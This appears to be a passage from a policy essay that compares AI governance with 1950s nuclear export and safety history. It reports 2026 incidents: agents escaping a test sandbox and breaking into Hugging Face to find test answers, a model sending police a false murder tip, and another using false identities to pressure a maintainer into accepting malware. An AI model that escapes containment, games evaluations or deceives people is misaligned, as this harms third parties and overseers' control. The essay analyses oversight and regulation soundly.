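An exporter's control over a customer depends on what the customer still needs after delivery. India needed nothing more from its suppliers once it had the CIRUS reactor and the heavy water, but it depended on American enriched fuel at Tarapur. The same principle applies to AI exports. A customer who uses a model over the internet loses access as soon as the developer closes the account. Someone who buys chips can keep using them for years, though newer chips gradually make them less competitive. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, can never take them back. French scientists made a similarly irreversible transfer in 1955, when they explained in Geneva how to extract plutonium.

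Washington has tried to sell chips and restrict them at the same time. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

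The Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. US Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the Justice Department took over in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not add the company to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, a week after it issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to verify where their chips are, which is similar to a nuclear safeguards inspection but more limited and privately run.

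American officials in the 1950s were slow to enforce the terms of their reactor sales because they were eager to win customers. The approvals of chip sales to China suggest that commercial and diplomatic aims can still outweigh security concerns, although Congress may object more strongly this time. In November it was considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

### Warnings from the promoters

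The heads of AI companies warn the public about their own products in terms that no AEC chairman used about reactors. Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Altman has also warned about less extreme harms. Lichtenberg's *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (2026) reports that he said in March 2026 that "the next few years are going to be a painful adjustment" for workers, and that he did not think anyone knew what to do about it.

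The contrast with the 1950s is large but not complete. Eisenhower described nuclear war vividly in the speech that launched Atoms for Peace, and the AEC published its own study of how bad a reactor accident could be. But the agency avoided suggesting publicly that its current work was endangering people, even when its medical director was privately worried.

AI developers have also held back work they considered unsafe. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was delaying the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were concerned about the model's unauthorised behaviour, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). In 1956, by contrast, the AEC issued the permit for the reactor at Lagoona Beach despite its own safety panel's doubts. OpenAI's decision is more encouraging, but the company could reverse it at any time, and it came after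 two months of damaging news.

Some officials distrust the warnings. Ferguson has said companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Outsiders cannot easily establish the developers' motives, and a company can sincerely fear a technology and still gain from a rule that burdens smaller rivals. How companies report their own failures is easier to check, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that those that warn about AI in general are often not quick to do so.

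| Incident in 2026 | Date | Developer's role became public | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test | May | 18 September | Google confirmed it after a newspaper's inquiry |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health-statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister announced it |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | From 9 July | 21 July | OpenAI announced it after Hugging Face had found the intrusion |
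| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic disclosed it in a report |

The delay was shortest, at 12 days, in the case where the victim had already noticed the attack. In the others it was between about 12 weeks and four months. Companies may have needed some of that time to find the incidents in their records. Anthropic, for example, reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to identify three break-ins that it disclosed in July. But Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long.

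Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI, traced attempted attacks on an American government website to agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. It also found similar attempts on a Canadian government website, but could not confidently link them to the company. Like the St. Louis survey of baby teeth, this work gave the public evidence independent of the organisation under suspicion.

### Hugging Face and the length of the delay

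The most serious of these incidents is the best test of whether public warnings shorten the delay. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had relaxed their usual restrictions because they were supposed to be working in an isolated environment. On 9 July an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. The agents then used stolen credentials to help them break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to the test.

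Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to its own models, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the attack to May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's own technical report.

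Lawmakers and state officials responded quickly by the standards of the 1950s. Two members of Congress introduced a bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Fifteen states demanded an explanation on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena on 21 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley put 16 questions to the company (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

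California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged at least 80 other incidents, according to Grande (2026), *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*. A court has yet to test those claims. The case also matters to historians because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages. Historians can judge the AEC's motives because they have its files, but nobody outside the AI companies yet has comparable evidence of whether executives ignored a warning in order to protect a product.

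METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published the first outside technical review of the attack on 26 August. The 91-page review was less independent than it looked. OpenAI had asked for it and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It therefore did not cover the weeks in May and June when the behaviour first appeared. Strauss had requested the National Academy of Sciences' review of radiation, but that review had outside funding and a much wider scope.

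If Alabama's subpoena counts as an independent check, it came about three months after the behaviour emerged, whereas the shortest delay for a reactor hazard in the 1950s was more than a year. If only a new federal rule counts, none had been made by early December, when Congress was still considering several bills.

The warnings may have prepared people to act. The sponsors of the July bill could hardly have written it from nothing in two days, and a draft of the FRONTIER Act was circulating in June, before the attack. A poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the November elections. A new group, Irreplaceable, is campaigning to halt the most advanced AI development and has modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

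The evidence is stronger that the incident itself forced officials to respond. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The White House responded that summer by obtaining voluntary commitments from the companies. Three years later, with much more capable models and a real attack to explain, it obtained another set of voluntary commitments. The state attorneys general could use their existing powers without the warnings, and Hugging Face would have reported a break-in to its systems regardless of what Altman had said about the future.

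The attack also exposed a gap in the proposed rules, much like the one that left weapons tests outside the radiation limits of the 1950s. The July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill it inspired might not have applied to it.

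European law has a similar weakness. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents after deciding that they had not volunteered enough. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt the Act applies, while a Commission official thinks it could if a model escapes a test and affects the European market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. The FRONTIER Act would go further than either law by letting the commerce secretary suspend a developer's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

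Exempting tests made more sense when a model that failed one could do little harm outside the laboratory. Now even tests run by outsiders can cause such harm. In the summer of 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into, and the model created false identities to press a real software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic said it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began".

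### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the most advanced AI efforts would probably need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, said the next month that he was open to the idea.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) borrows more directly from Eisenhower. Countries that joined his proposed arrangement would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep powerful chips away from anyone who might undercut the rules. The proposal improves on Atoms for Peace, which sent reactors abroad long before there was a general system of inspection, by making safety rules part of the bargain from the start.

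Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis took the opposite view in a 2023 article for the research institute Chatham House, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. The most obvious problem is that software is so easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, fills a terabyte of storage. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in

8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

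The original would still be in place, so an inspector who compared the inventory with the records, as the Agency does with plutonium, would find nothing missing.

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that checking an agreement on large-scale AI training could be about as manageable as checking nuclear arms treaties, if governments first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing a company's secrets. Advanced chips come from far fewer suppliers than reactors did after 1953, when Canada and France were ready to sell reactors that the United States would not.

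But a limit on chips, unlike a limit on plutonium, will become less effective as training methods improve. Suppose the number of chips needed to train the same model halves each year. After three years, a rule that covered anyone with 10,000 chips would have to cover anyone with 1,250 to control the same capability. Inspectors would also need to keep up with what the models could do. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack emerged and caused harm in about two months, while the AI Kill Switch Act would give officials 90 days to write the first rules.

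The speed of AI development has one advantage for regulators. Once builders had poured the concrete for a reactor, a safety change could cost millions of dollars and take years. An AI developer can restrict a model or change its training within days or weeks, so even a late rule can take effect quickly, except on weights that others have already copied.

The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency also suggests caution about what an institution can do by itself. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the failed attempts at nuclear control between 1944 and 1951. They found that radical schemes could win wide support when people were frightened, but some of it was cynical, and secrecy made agreement harder. The agency that governments eventually created had to promote atomic energy as well as inspect it, and for years its inspectors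 could visit few plants.

An AI agency that shared the technology and inspected its use would have the same two jobs as the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would also have to inspect private companies, because a model's dangers can appear in its developer's own tests before it has any customers. Altman's 2023 proposal would allow such inspections, but the accord he signed in 2026 lets OpenAI choose its auditor.
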